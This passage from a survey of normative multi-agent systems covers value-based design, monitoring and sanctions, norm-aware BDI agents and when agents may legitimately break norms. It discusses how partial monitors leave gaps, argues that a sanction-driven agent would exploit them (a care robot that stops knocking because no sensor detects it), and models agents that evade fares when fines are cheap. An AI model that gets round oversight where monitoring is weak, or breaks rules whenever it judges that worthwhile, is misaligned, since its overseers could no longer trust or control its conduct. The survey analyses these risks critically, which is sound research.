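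| 4 | Fit values to the domain, the stakeholder and the part of the WIT pattern | consider values from commerce and transport, not health care |
| 5 | Derive values from goals, then check them against three categories | the railway wants to fill trains, and sound management guides how |
| 6 | Interpret each value as means and ends | flexibility means last-minute purchases, through later deadlines and station machines |
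| 7 | Find observable features and thresholds | late purchases should exceed 10 per cent of sales |
| 8 | Represent the value in the design | allow purchases and returns until five minutes before departure |
| 9 | Measure satisfaction on an ordered scale | for example, from "unacceptable" to "very satisfactory" |
| 10 | Combine the scores for different values | weigh flexibility against the railway's return on investment |
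| 11 | If the result is unsatisfactory, go back through the steps | change a norm, a measure or a threshold |

The three categories in the fifth heuristic are thoroughness (technical quality), mindfulness (effects on the people who use the system or live with it) and responsibility (effects on stakeholders and the wider context). They work better as reminders than as a classification. For example, Noriega and colleagues include security in their definition of thoroughness but label Easyrider's "secure transactions" as mindfulness and responsibility.

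The eighth heuristic allows three kinds of representation: norms, additions that make a new action possible, such as a ticket machine, and information that may influence people. The railway wants to support sustainable development, so it shows banners about the benefits of train travel and later polls passengers to find out whether they noticed.

The heuristics can expose a conflict before the system launches. The railway interprets an adequate return on investment as filling 60 to 80 per cent of the seats in a carriage. Suppose a carriage has 100 seats and 75 passengers hold tickets, but 20 of them return their tickets six minutes before departure. Sales close a minute later, and the train leaves with 55 passengers. The norm allowing late returns has given those 20 people flexibility but pushed the railway below its threshold. Under the eleventh heuristic, the designers could allow purchases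 until the last five minutes but require returns an hour earlier, or the railway could accept emptier trains, though the heuristics don't determine which is better.

The measure of flexibility is also doubtful, because it measures how many people buy late instead of how free they are to do so. If the website fails every morning, more people will buy late and the score will rise. A passenger who books early because she knows she can change her ticket lowers the score.

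Noriega and colleagues call the heuristics work in progress and Easyrider a "toy example". The proposal draws on long experience with online institutions and policy simulations, but they report no deployment of Easyrider and no comparison with designers working without the heuristics. The example shows that the steps can be followed on paper. To show that the heuristics help, researchers would have to give several teams the same brief, giving only some of them the heuristics, and ask users to judge the results.

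### Blocking a violation or responding to it

For each norm, designers choose between regimentation, which makes a violation impossible, and enforcement, which responds to it. *Regulated MAS*, by Noriega, Chopra and colleagues, illustrates the difference with a bank. The bank's software can ensure that an account is never overdrawn, but it can't stop a customer from writing a cheque for more than the account holds, because designers can regiment only what happens inside the system.

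Regimentation is right for Ana's bid. The software has exact figures for the price and her credit, rejecting the bid takes almost no resources, and she would hardly ever have a good reason to bid money she doesn't have. But Easyrider's travel agencies also have to pay what they owe the railway, and software cannot make an agency solvent. In Noriega and colleagues' design, each agency therefore posts a bond in advance, which the institution can use to cover any harm, and the institution fines agencies for mishaps. The bond lets the institution impose a penalty within the system for conduct outside it. It may also keep out small agencies that cannot spare the money, although "fair competition" is on the agencies' own list of values.

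In *Modeling Agent Institutions*, Fornara, Lopes Cardoso and colleagues say that some settings, such as electronic markets, may need full regimentation, while others, such as conflict resolution, may not need it. This seems right, because people in a dispute often need to raise something that isn't on the list of permitted messages.

Regimentation can be difficult even inside a system. Alechina, Bulling and colleagues point out in *Practical Run-Time Norm Enforcement with Bounded Lookahead* that a norm designers can enforce in theory may not be enforceable in practice. Suppose the care robot must always be able to reach a resident within two minutes. Software that intervenes only at the last step before a violation acts too late, because once the battery is flat the robot can no longer comply. The software has to look ahead and send the robot to its charger while it still has power.

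### What a monitor misses

Enforcement depends on detecting violations. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues observe that prohibitions are harder to monitor than obligations, since agents that have met an obligation usually have reason to show it. The care robot can produce a record of its call, but somebody would have to watch it continuously to establish that it never films in a bedroom.

Dastani, Torroni and Yorke-Smith, in *Monitoring norms*, call a monitor partial if it cannot distinguish between some of the things that might have happened. Suppose a nurse may enter Ruth's room at night only if the robot has called and she has knocked. A door sensor and the call log show whether the robot called, but not whether the nurse knocked. The home could add a microphone, but it would also pick up everything Ruth says. Dastani and colleagues describe another option, which is to weaken the norm to fit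 the monitor. The home would then require only that the robot has called. The monitor would catch every violation of this weaker norm, but nurses could enter without knocking.

Monitoring also requires money and attention. In *Resource-bounded Norm Monitoring In Multi-agent Systems*, Criado notes that researchers often assume it is free or unlimited, and proposes a monitor that selects which resources to use. In *Selective Norm Monitoring*, Criado and Such select which agents to watch, and find that this significantly increases the number of violations detected.

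However, selective monitoring can give a misleading picture of individuals. Suppose two nurses each make 100 visits and forget to knock on ten of them. If an inspector watches 80 of the first nurse's visits and 20 of the second's, the records will show about eight violations for the first and two for the second. A manager who uses these records to decide whom to watch next will keep concluding that the first nurse is worse.

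A monitor can also detect a violation correctly but attribute it to the wrong agent. If a nurse must arrive within five minutes of the robot's call but the network takes four minutes to deliver it, she may break the norm through no fault of her own. Dastani and colleagues list assigning blame among the open challenges.

A central monitor is a single point of failure and gathers sensitive information in one place. Several monitors can share the work, but they have to exchange information, which delays detection. The members of a group can also monitor one another, though a nurse, for example, may not want to report a friend. Still, Dastani and colleagues cite a field study in which people in three cultural settings enforced norms against littering, even when doing so disadvantaged them.

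A 2018 survey found that most designs for normative systems treat the monitor as an abstract component and seldom implement it. Examples include Islander and Ameli, the tools behind electronic institutions such as the fish market. This is less surprising for these tools because they reject every invalid message, which leaves fewer violations to detect.

### From detection to response

Fornara and colleagues distinguish material sanctions, such as fines, which take effect immediately, from social ones, which damage an agent's reputation and last longer. A bad reputation is a penalty only if other agents act on it. Noriega, Chopra and colleagues distinguish sanctions by purpose. Some compensate the injured party, which they call "retribution" (the usual term is restitution), and others deter future violations. An agency that fails to pay the railway might have to pay the debt as compensation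 and a fine as a deterrent.

*An Agent-Centric Perspective on Norm Enforcement and Sanctions* (Yan, Nardin and colleagues, 2024) builds on an earlier model that divides the response to a violation into five jobs. In the care home, these might apply when a nurse keeps arriving late.

| Job | What it involves | In the care home |
|---|---|---|
| Detector | notice conduct that a norm covers | the log shows that she took nine minutes instead of five |
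| Evaluator | decide whether this is a violation and choose a sanction, if any | it is the third time, and she had no emergency, so a warning is suitable |
| Executor | apply the sanction | the manager warns her |
| Controller | check whether the sanction works | her arrival times do not improve over the next month |
| Legislator | revise the norms and sanctions | the home extends the limit or rosters a second nurse |

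Keeping detection separate from evaluation allows for excuses. In one of Yan and colleagues' examples, an agent called Alice has three seconds to complete a task. If she fails and is not in an emergency, the system decides on a fine, and another agent, Bob, has two seconds to impose it. If Bob fails, the system removes him. Bob's duty helps ensure that the fine is imposed, but the emergency exception covers only Alice, so the system removes Bob even if he has a good excuse.

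Yan and colleagues also apply their design to a laboratory plant that fills bottles with yogurt. One program estimates how fast liquid flows through a valve, and the program that runs the filling station checks the result. When bottles contain the wrong amount, the station's program can correct the estimate. After three consecutive failures, it orders the valve to clean itself. After five, the program that manages the whole plant stops sending orders to the station and asks a person to repair it.

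These sanctions work more like repairs than punishments. A fine deters only an agent that takes future costs into account, but cleaning a clogged valve helps regardless of how the valve's program makes decisions. Yan and colleagues leave out the controller and the legislator for simplicity, and they have not yet tested the design on the real plant. It is therefore unknown whether the sanctions improve the filling, and the design has no component to check this.

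Mistakes in monitoring also affect how large a fine has to be. Suppose an agent gains *g* by violating a norm, the monitor catches a violation with probability *p* and wrongly accuses a compliant agent with probability *q*, and the fine is *f*. On average, a violator gains *g* − *pf*, while a compliant agent loses *qf*. Provided *p* is greater than *q*, complying is the better choice for a self-interested agent when

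*f* > *g* / (*p* − *q*)

If an agent gains €10 from a violation, and the monitor catches a quarter of violations and wrongly accuses 5 per cent of compliant agents, the fine must exceed €50 to deter violations. Compliant agents then lose at least €2.50 per transaction on average, so those that earn only €2 per transaction would do better to leave. If the monitor catches half of all violations and wrongly accuses 1 per cent of compliant agents, a fine of just over €20 is enough, and compliant agents lose about 20 cents per transaction on average.

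Fornara and colleagues describe a similar side effect of deterrence, where heavier sanctions make signing a contract riskier. Their model adjusts sanctions to secure compliance without driving too many agents away. In many cases, better monitoring would secure the same compliance less harshly.

### Changing the rules

When a system misses its aims and violations are widespread, enforcement may be too weak. But Noriega, Chopra and colleagues point out that a norm can also make the whole system perform worse when agents comply with it. In the care home, every nurse might arrive within five minutes by leaving other residents half dressed. Stricter enforcement would make this worse, so the home has to change the norm.

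Designers can let a system revise its own norms by specifying in advance which changes it may make and when. For example, the home could extend the limit to seven minutes whenever only one nurse is on duty. This works only for situations that somebody foresaw, so it would not help if the lift broke down and nobody had planned for that.

The company behind the online game *League of Legends* has revised its response to abusive players several times. As Noriega and colleagues recount, a jury of selected players judged complaints at first. An automated system then replaced the jury, and critics objected that it was not transparent. The company later added rewards, letting players honour teammates who behaved well. None of these revisions changed who wrote the rules, and critics still objected that the company alone decides what breaks them.

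### Can an institution carry values?

Noriega and colleagues want online institutions to be "provably aligned" with values. They assume that designers can use observable facts about a system's state to measure how well it serves a value, and that the owner, engineers and users can agree on the values, goals and measures.

A system can fail to serve a value even when everyone follows its rules. Suppose the buyers in the fish market privately agree not to bid above €55. Every later message is valid, and every sale is above the reserve price, but the sellers no longer get a competitive price. The institution has no record of the agreement. Comparing the market's average prices with those of other harbours might reveal that something was wrong, but not who was responsible. This partly supports Noriega and colleagues, since a better measure would help, but somebody first has to suspect the problem.

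Noriega and colleagues weaken their own safeguard by allowing a value to count as satisfied in advance. They say that if Easyrider requires bonds, regulates them properly and enforces them strictly, the owner may already consider accountability satisfactory. But an agency could lose part of its bond because a bank delayed its payment, and have nobody to explain this to. Most people would expect accountability to include a hearing, and the railway can't tell whether agencies get one until the system is in use.

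Naming a norm after a value also does not settle whose understanding of that value it serves. Noriega and colleagues give the example of a "fairness" norm at Uber that assigns a rider the closest available car but gives priority to cars with better ratings. Riders may think this fair, but drivers may not if they are new and have few ratings, or if passengers mark them down because of an accent. The software could apply the norm perfectly without serving fairness as those drivers understand it.

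The owner's power in the design process makes this harder to correct. Users' values take precedence when the system is evaluated, but the owner has "the last word" on the final assessment and decides whether to launch the system or release a new version. The method requires designers to account explicitly only for the values of direct stakeholders. "Indirect stakeholders" are people whom the system affects but who neither use it directly nor take part in decisions. If the care home treats its nurses as the robot's users, then Ruth, whom the robot watches while she sleeps, is an indirect stakeholder, and designers need not explicitly account for her values.

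Written rules give people something definite to challenge. For example, a driver can dispute a published norm about ratings more easily than a dispatcher's unstated preference.

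## How a norm-aware agent decides whether to comply

Much of the research on how software can consider norms and sanctions when deciding what to do uses BDI agents, which are programmed in terms of beliefs, desires and intentions. Beliefs are what the agent takes to be true about the world and itself. Desires, which programmers usually call goals, are what it is trying to bring about, and intentions are the plans it has committed to.

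### Goals and plans

A BDI agent usually chooses its plans from a library that its programmer supplies. Each plan specifies the goal it serves, the condition for using it, and a body of actions and further goals. Winikoff and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to get to work. It can walk if the distance is short, drive if it has a car, take a rideshare, or use public transport. The public transport plan has four steps: go to the station, board the train, wait for the right stop, and get off.

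Programmers draw such a library as a goal-plan tree. Each goal branches into alternative plans, and the agent needs only one of them to succeed. Each plan branches into actions and further goals, all of which the agent has to complete. In a care robot's tree, the goal "respond to a fall" might have two plans, one to call the nurse at once and one to ask the resident first.

The commuter's tree contains nothing about tickets, so if the agent takes the train, it will travel without one and violate a norm it has no information about.

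### Three abilities

Winikoff and colleagues argue that a norm-aware agent must be able to add steps to a plan to comply with a norm, such as buying a ticket before boarding a train. It must also be able to violate a norm knowingly, after considering the consequences, and to choose a different plan because of a norm, such as driving when the ticket makes the train too expensive.

An agent without the first ability can comply only by giving up the train. Without the second, it has to obey even in an emergency. Without the third, it chooses the train as if the journey were free and considers the ticket only afterwards. Winikoff and colleagues compare earlier designs by these abilities:

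| Design | Adds steps to comply | Violates knowingly | Changes plan because of a norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meneguzzi and Luck (2009) | no | no | only by suppressing plans |
| N-2APL (2012) | no | yes | no |
| JaCaMo (2013) | no | yes | no |
| N-Jason (2014) | no | yes | yes |
| ν-BDI (2015) | no | yes | yes |
| Winikoff and colleagues (2026) | yes | yes | yes |

Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck's agent gains a new goal when it receives an obligation, and it stops using any plan that contains a prohibited action. It cannot decide that a violation would be worthwhile. JaCaMo, a platform that combines the agent language Jason with tools for describing organisations, notifies an agent when it has a new obligation. The agent can ignore the notice, but the platform provides no method for deciding whether to do so.

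*Programming Norm-Aware Agents* (Alechina, Dastani and Logan, 2012) provides a method for deciding whether to comply through N-2APL, a programming language for agents that have to fit their goals and obligations into limited time. Each obligation has a deadline and a sanction, and the programmer ranks the agent's goals and possible sanctions together by importance. The paper's example is an agent that has agreed to review papers for conferences and then has to deal with a family emergency.

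Suppose it is 1 pm and the emergency will take two hours. A review for a major conference will take three hours, a review for a small workshop will take one, and both are due at 5 pm. (The times are invented.) The agent considers the tasks in order of importance. It schedules the emergency for 1 pm to 3 pm, which leaves too little time for the conference review, so it drops that review and accepts the damage to its reputation. The workshop review still fits, so the agent does it.

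The ranking is strict, so no number of workshop reviews can outweigh one conference review. Alechina and colleagues chose this partly to keep the calculation manageable, since finding the best possible set of plans is NP-complete. N-2APL instead guarantees only that the agent never drops a plan for the sake of less important ones. If three tasks are equally important and the first clashes with both of the others, the agent may do only the first when it could have done the other two. But the scheduling time grows at most with the square of the number of plans. The method also assumes that the agent has accurate advance information about how long each plan will take.

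The table may slightly understate what N-2APL can do. Its agents reject any plan that would violate a prohibition more important than the plan's goal, and can then use another plan for the same goal if they have one. This lets a norm change an agent's plan in a limited way, but the agents don't compare the remaining plans by what each would cost in tickets and fines.

N-Jason extends Jason with deadlines and priorities in a similar way. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues' ν-BDI, presented in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations*, restricts how an agent carries out a plan instead of removing the whole plan. In their example, software assistants help emergency teams during a flood. One plan is to isolate a high-risk area, evacuate its residents to another area and send in emergency services, but a norm forbids evacuating people to an unsafe area. Isolating area 2 makes area 3 unsafe,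 so the agent keeps the plan but rules out area 3 as the destination, and can still send people to area 4.

If every version of a plan would violate some norm, a ν-BDI agent can violate norms selectively, a few at a time, until it finds a way to reach its goal. It may also violate a norm because doing so has higher utility. To predict which norms a plan would violate, the agent needs to know the effects of every action, and Meneguzzi and colleagues assume that actions always succeed. That assumption can fail in a real flood, where an agent might send people to area 4 and find the road under water.

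Researchers sometimes classify these designs differently. Winikoff and colleagues say that NBDI, another design of the period, allows violations, while Yan and colleagues say its agents select only desires that comply with the norms they have adopted. Both descriptions could be correct if an agent can break a norm by declining to adopt it.

There is also little evidence about how such agents perform with people. Dybalova (2017), in *Flexible Autonomy and Context in Human-Agent Collectives*, implemented N-2APL and connected it to software that issues norms and sanctions. Mixed teams of people and agents then used it in Colored Trails, a computer game for studying how people and agents interact. Dybalova concluded that norms can coordinate such teams and adjust how much freedom each member has. Most designs have less evidence behind them, but this test used a game with norms written for it,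 which is much simpler than a flood.

### Turning a norm into plans

The earlier designs in the table also require changes to the agent's programming language or platform. Winikoff and colleagues avoid this by turning the norm into goals and plans, which any BDI agent can already process. This takes four steps, using the parts of the ADICO scheme.

The programmer first writes a small goal-plan tree for the norm. The goal is to deal with the norm, and there are three plans for it:

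- violate the norm, which for the ticket means doing nothing;
- comply, which means buying a ticket;
- do nothing because the norm does not apply, for example because the traveller is a small child.

The tree for a prohibition has the same three plans, but the forbidden action belongs to the plan that violates the norm. If passengers must not make phone calls on the train, an agent complies by doing nothing and violates the norm by making a call.

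Next, the programmer links the norm's tree to the agent's ordinary plans at a point where the agent can still comply. If the railway sells tickets online, the link can go at the start of the public transport plan. If it sells them only at the station, the link has to come after the agent arrives there and before it boards. For a prohibition, the programmer replaces every occurrence of the forbidden action with a link. An agent about to make a phone call on the train then has to deal with the norm first.

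In the third step, the programmer labels the plans with their consequences, which Winikoff and colleagues call "valuings". Driving is fast and has a medium cost, while public transport is slower but sustainable. The plan to violate the norm is labelled with an expected fine and a loss of reputation, and the plan to comply is labelled with the price of a ticket, which is marked as money spent on a public good. The labels on the norm's tree also count towards the public transport plan, so the agent can consider the ticket before it decides how to travel.

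Finally, the programmer specifies which consequences the agent prefers. At run time, the agent chooses a plan only if no other usable plan for the same goal is preferable. Preferences don't have to be numbers, and they can leave two plans unranked, so that the agent may choose either. They must not be circular, since an agent that preferred the train to the car, the car to walking and walking to the train would have no best plan.

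### The ticket, the fine and the car

The commuter in the example compares speed first and considers cost only when two options are equally fast. A commuter that doesn't value sustainability drives, or takes a rideshare if it has no car. The ticket norm never affects it because the train is slower.

An agent that values sustainability treats a sustainable option as one step faster than it is. The train then ties with the car on speed, so the agent chooses by cost. On an arbitrary scale, a rideshare costs 3, driving costs 2, a train ticket costs 1 and the expected fine for riding without one is 1.5. The expected fine depends on the size of the fine and how likely the agent thinks it is to be caught. Multiplying a fine of 15 by a one in ten chance of an inspection would give 1.5, but Winikoff and colleagues deliberately don't require multiplication, because people seldom reason that way.

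The agent also multiplies the ticket price by a factor that reflects how it regards spending on public goods. A factor below 1 means it minds such spending less than other spending.

| Factor | What the ticket counts as | Expected fine | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 | buys a ticket |
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | buys a ticket |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | rides without a ticket |

The agent stops buying a ticket when the factor passes 1.5. An agent with a factor of 1, which treats a ticket like any other purchase, still buys one because it is cheaper than the expected fine. Winikoff and colleagues needed an agent that minds paying for public transport twice as much as paying for anything else to produce a violation. If fewer inspections lowered the expected fine to 0.8, an agent with a factor of 1 would also ride without a ticket.

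The third ability appears when driving becomes cheaper. Without the norm, the train costs nothing in this model, so an agent that values sustainability takes it. With the norm, an agent with a factor of 1 pays at least 1, whether it complies or not. Driving usually costs 2, which is still worse, so Winikoff and colleagues suppose that it costs less than both the ticket and the expected fine. They give no figure, but it has to be below 1. At 0.8, for example, the agent drives instead of taking the train.

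This agent has violated nothing, but a transport authority might not welcome the result, because its ticket norm has led someone who cares about sustainability to travel by car. To predict the effects of a fare or a fine, an authority would need agents that can switch to a car, because agents that could only comply or cheat would all stay on the train.

Because the example's preferences put speed before cost, no fine can make the agent take a slower option. Suppose the city required a permit for driving in the centre, with a fine of 100 for drivers without one. An agent that didn't value sustainability might switch to a rideshare, which is just as fast, but it would never switch to the train. The loss of reputation has no effect either, since the preferences compare only speed, cost and sustainability. A programmer who noticed these problems could fix both without changing the method.

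### One commuter is a small test

Winikoff and colleagues implemented the whole example in Jason and showed that the agent complies, violates or drives depending on the preferences. They then made several changes to test how easily a programmer can revise the norms. To exempt young children, and older people outside peak hours, they only had to redefine "passenger".

Another change let some passengers buy cheaper concession tickets if they carried a card proving they were entitled to them. This required a new tree with four plans, because a passenger could now cheat either by travelling without a ticket or by buying a concession ticket without carrying the card. The existing code hardly changed. In a further test, the agent could work from home, but a norm limited this to three days a week. Once it reached the limit, it set out for the office. If the journey failed and it was going to be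 late for a meeting, it broke the norm and worked from home.

These tests show that the method can produce all three kinds of behaviour and that a programmer can add a norm without rewriting the rest of the agent, but not that it works on a larger scale. Winikoff and colleagues didn't measure how much the extra reasoning slows an agent down, and they say that finding out would require a more complex system. They also regard the small size of the changes as evidence that the approach is usable, but they made the changes themselves. Other programmers would have to try it to confirm this, especially since a person has to find every point in the agent's plans where a norm might apply. If the programmer overlooks a step that makes a phone call, the agent will make that call without considering the norm.

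The method has trouble with prohibitions on a state of affairs, such as "do not be on a train without a ticket". To avoid a state, an agent has to predict which of its actions would lead to it, which ordinary BDI platforms cannot do. Winikoff and colleagues suggest prohibiting the action that usually causes the state, so that an agent without a ticket must not board. This often works, but it fails if a passenger's ticket expires during a delayed journey, because the passenger is then on the train without a valid ticket despite having boarded with one.

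The method also doesn't yet handle norms that change while the agent is running. The agent stores costs as beliefs, so a higher fine would be a simple update, but a programmer currently has to write the plans and links for a new norm in advance. An institution that revises its rules often, as the care home might, would have to keep updating its robots by hand.

### Complying because it pays

In the ticket example, even the public-spirited agent complies only because of the fine. With a factor of 0.5, the ticket counts as 0.5, so the agent buys one if the expected fine is higher than that. If the railway dismissed its inspectors, reducing the expected fine to zero, the agent would stop buying tickets. Its regard for public goods halves the expected fine needed to make it comply, but with any positive factor, some fine is still needed.

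Alechina and colleagues explain in a footnote that their agent does not regard meeting an obligation as desirable in itself and complies only to avoid the sanction. This matters when a deadline has passed. An N-2APL agent drops an obligation it can no longer meet in time, because it will incur the sanction anyway. Suppose the care robot has to call the nurse within two minutes of a fall, and a fault delays it for three minutes. An N-2APL robot with no other reason to call would not make the call, although Ruth is still on the floor and a late call would help her almost as much as one made on time.

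Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges everyone the same fair price because honesty is good for business. The shopkeeper does what duty requires, but not because duty requires it, so in Kant's view the action has no moral worth. Similarly, an agent that buys a ticket to avoid a fine is norm-aware, but this does not make it ethical.

One reply is that the moral worth of a machine's motives may not matter. The railway needs passengers to pay, and an agent that responds reliably to fines is easier to govern than one with its own principles, which might decide that public transport should be free. An institution usually cannot inspect an agent's reasoning anyway. If it can observe only conduct, it can set the fine high enough to deter violations and ignore motives.

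Sanctions work only as well as the monitoring behind them. An agent that responds only to sanctions has a reason to exploit every gap in the monitoring, and a capable agent will find more gaps than a careless one. Since the care home's door sensor cannot detect a knock, a robot that considers only the expected sanction would stop knocking, while one that gives some weight to residents' privacy would continue. Institutions already rely on people to show this kind of restraint, because they cannot watch everyone all the time.

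An agent built with Winikoff and colleagues' method need not be like the shopkeeper. They introduce their labels partly because people who follow a norm may also feel like good citizens, which a comparison of prices leaves out. A programmer could label one of the robot's plans "intrudes on a resident" and make the robot prefer plans without this label, whatever the fine. But the robot would then be only as ethical as its labels and preferences, and the method does not help the programmer choose them.

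### Breaking a norm for a good reason

Alechina and colleagues call an agent "social" if it ranks all its obligations above its own goals, and "selfish" if it does the reverse. These names can be misleading, because an agent's own goal may be to help someone. Suppose the care home obliges its robot to finish a patrol by three in the morning, and the robot has its own goal of staying with anyone who has fallen until help arrives. If Ruth falls at ten to three, the "social" robot leaves her on the floor to finish its patrol, and the "selfish" one stays with her.

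A designer could add an exception for falls to the patrol norm, as developers do with the "unless" clauses of SLEEC rules. When designers can foresee an exception, this is probably better than relying on the robot's judgement, because people can inspect the rule beforehand. But designers will not foresee every case, such as a gas leak or a confused resident trying to leave the building in the snow. A robot that can never violate a norm will continue its patrol in any case they did not list.

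In *Norm Deviation in Multiagent Systems*, Singh and Singh use court cases to explore when an agent may legitimately deviate from a norm. They argue that sanctions cannot settle the matter, since the sanction should depend on whether the violation was legitimate. They group the possible reasons for deviating into four kinds: the interests of the person the agent represents, that person's values, the public interest, and protest against the norm itself.

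In *Ploof v. Putnam* (Vermont Supreme Court, 1908), a family caught in a storm tied their boat to a private dock. The owner's employee untied it, and the storm destroyed the boat and injured the family. The court held that necessity justified tying up at the dock, so the family had not trespassed. An agent that considered only the usual penalty for trespass might also have tied up there, but for the wrong reason, and it would have stayed out in the storm if the penalty had been large enough.

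Singh and Singh also conclude from *Palsgraf v. Long Island Railroad* that an agent has no duty to break a norm when it cannot predict that following the norm will cause harm. In that case, railway workers helped a man onto a moving train, and he dropped a package that turned out to contain fireworks. The explosion knocked over a scale on the platform, which injured Mrs Palsgraf. New York's highest court found that the railway was not negligent, because the workers could not have foreseen this harm. Similarly, the robot that smells gas should leave its patrol, but it would not be to blame for continuing if it had no way to detect the danger.

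Three tests adapted from the philosopher Jürgen Habermas can be used to assess a particular violation. Suppose a self-driving car crosses onto the wrong side of the road to avoid a collision. The objective test is whether a collision was really about to happen, and the subjective test is whether the car believed it was. The practical test is whether crossing was sensible in the circumstances, since swerving into heavy traffic to avoid a minor bump could cause a worse accident. The tests can give different results, because a car with a faulty sensor may believe a collision is about to happen when it isn't.

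Such errors are the strongest reason to be cautious about letting agents violate norms. Suppose a driverless taxi is allowed to speed when it detects that its passenger is having a medical emergency. In this invented example, emergencies occur on one ride in a thousand. The taxi detects 95 per cent of them but also raises a false alarm on 1 per cent of ordinary rides. In a thousand rides, it will speed about eleven times, and only about one of those will be a real emergency. A taxi that never speeds would fail that passenger, but a taxi with this detector would endanger other people on about ten rides with no emergency.

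The taxi could still be allowed to speed in some cases, such as when the passenger confirms the emergency or the road is empty. A more accurate detector would also strengthen the case for letting it speed. Letting an agent violate norms is safer when its mistakes are rare or do little harm. A care robot that wrongly interrupts its patrol wastes a few minutes, so it can reasonably have more freedom than the taxi.

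Designers can also misuse the freedom to violate norms. Singh and Singh mention that Tesla announced an "assertive" driving mode in which a car might roll through a stop sign, although traffic laws generally require a full stop. The company made this violation part of normal driving, so any car in that mode could repeat it without an emergency or any assessment of the particular junction.

### Telling one violation from another

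A speed camera records the same violation whether a taxi is rushing a passenger to hospital or saving two minutes on an empty road. Slavkovik and colleagues argue that an institution should respond differently to these two cases, and they distinguish four kinds of deliberate violation.

| Kind | Example | What the institution should do |
|---|---|---|
| Direct disobedience | a taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | impose the sanction and check whether monitoring is adequate |
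| Exception | a taxi speeds because its passenger is in a medical emergency | record the violation but waive the sanction |
| Civil disobedience | activists openly post banned images of breastfeeding in order to change the ban | impose the sanction and consider changing the norm |
| Trolling | a rich owner's car always speeds, to show that fines don't matter to the owner | impose the sanction and review it, but leave the norm alone |

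To tell these apart, the institution needs the agent's reasons and must check those reasons against the evidence. If it cannot confirm a claim, it treats the violation as direct disobedience. A commuter agent that explained "I had no ticket because the fine was cheap" would have given an honest explanation but no justification. To claim an exception, an agent must be able to show what it was protecting, so it needs information about more than prices.

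Slavkovik and colleagues also describe how an agent could weigh such reasons before it acts. It compares its options in pairs and keeps two totals for each option, one for the reasons that support it and one for the reasons that count against its rival. In their example, an activist's agent chooses between openly posting a banned image and obeying the ban:

| Option | Reasons for it | Reasons against the other option |
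|---|---|---|
| Post openly | 8 | 5 |
| Obey | 4 | 3 |

Posting the protest is acceptable because the 8 points in its favour are at least as many as the 3 against it. It is also required because the 5 points against obeying outnumber the 4 in favour. Two of those 4 points come from the risk that the platform will ban the account, a sanction that counts as one reason among several. If that risk counted for 3 points, the points for obeying would rise to 5, and posting would still be acceptable but no longer required.

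Slavkovik and colleagues made up the weights to illustrate their method, which they have not tested. They also assume that the institution classifies every violation correctly, and they leave appeals to later work. Both limitations matter most for agents that act for good reasons they cannot prove. If a taxi speeds to hospital with a sick passenger who recovers on the way, it may have no evidence of an emergency, and the institution would fine it like any other speeding car.

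A reliable waiver could make the two kinds of agent behave more alike. If the institution waives the fine for speeding in a real emergency, an agent that considers only time and money has one less reason to drive slowly when a passenger is ill. It will still drive slowly if speeding uses more energy and it has no reason to consider the passenger's condition.

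## Agents that take other people's interests into account

The commuter agent in the ticket example compares speeds, prices and fines. It takes other people's interests into account only if a programmer has labelled a plan with them. Some researchers have built agents that estimate how each action would affect everyone involved. These agents need a rule for combining different people's gains and losses. Moral philosophers have proposed many such rules, which often conflict.

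*Principles for Macro Ethics of Sociotechnical Systems* (Woodgate and Ajmeri, 2022) surveys the ethical principles that computer scientists have used. It defines an ethical principle as a rule, inferred from a philosophical theory, that a program can carry out, such as the utilitarian rule of maximising total welfare. It puts general standards such as autonomy and privacy in a separate category, "AI keystones". An early version of the survey covered 60 papers and arranged the principles in a tree with 25 nodes. *Ethical Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Woodgate, 2025) reports that the published version has 21 principles.

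The literature covers ethical principles unevenly, with 22 entries for utilitarianism in the early version's tables and two for "do no harm". Many authors also invoke "deontology" or "consequentialism" without saying which version they mean, so a programmer has nothing definite to implement.

### Why one principle misleads

Suppose the care home is choosing between three schedules for its robot's evening rounds and scores how well each would suit Ruth and two neighbours. The scores are invented.

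| Schedule | Ruth | Ada | Ben | Total | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 | 20 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | 3 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The first schedule is best under utilitarianism, although Ruth gets little from it. The second is best under maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst-off person fares best. It gives Ruth one point more than the first schedule does, but gives Ada and Ben five points less each. The third is best under strict equality, although it is no better for Ruth than the first and much worse for Ada and Ben.

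Woodgate concludes that every principle has some counter-intuitive implications, and that it is reasonable to use each one where it works best. Somebody then has to judge where each principle works best. Somebody also has to decide what the scores measure because, as Woodgate and Ajmeri point out, a principle can't be applied without a definition of welfare.

The political philosopher John Rawls proposed maximin for judging how a whole society distributes its benefits. Two of the best-developed designs apply it to the decisions of individual agents.

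### Where to share a location

Ajmeri, Guo and colleagues (2020) illustrate the first design, Elessar, with a phone app that shares its user's location. Frank, a student, has promised his mother, Grace, to tell her where he is when he is away from home. In Times Square he meets his uncle Harold, who has forbidden him to share Harold's location publicly. While they are together, sharing Frank's location also reveals Harold's. Frank cares most about pleasure and recognition, and Harold cares most about privacy.

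The app can share with everyone, with common friends or only with Grace. It chooses as follows.

1. For each person's values, it estimates how well each option serves them. These estimates take account of the norms in force and the sanctions for breaking them.
2. It finds the best and worst estimate for each value across the options.
3. It calculates each option's loss on each value. The loss is zero for the option that serves the value best and equals the value's full weight, *w*, for the one that serves it worst:

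 loss = *w* × (best − actual) ÷ (best − worst)

 If all the options serve a value equally well, the loss is zero.
4. It adds up an option's losses to get S, the total loss.
5. It takes the largest of those losses to get R, the worst individual loss.
6. It combines the two, after putting each on a scale from 0 (the best option) to 1 (the worst):

 Q = *k* × (S − lowest S) ÷ (highest S − lowest S) + (1 − *k*) × (R − lowest R) ÷ (highest R − lowest R)

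7. It picks the option with the lowest Q, provided that option beats the runner-up by a set margin or is also best on both S and R. Otherwise it may pick any option within the margin.

The number *k* determines how much the total matters compared with the worst loss. In the example, *k* is 0.5. Harold's privacy has a weight of 4, Frank's pleasure and recognition have 2 each, and everything else has 1. Only four of the values produce losses.

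| Share with | Frank's pleasure | Frank's recognition | Frank's security | Harold's privacy | S | R | Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| everyone | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 4 | 4.5 | 4 | 0.50 |
| common friends | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 1.00 |
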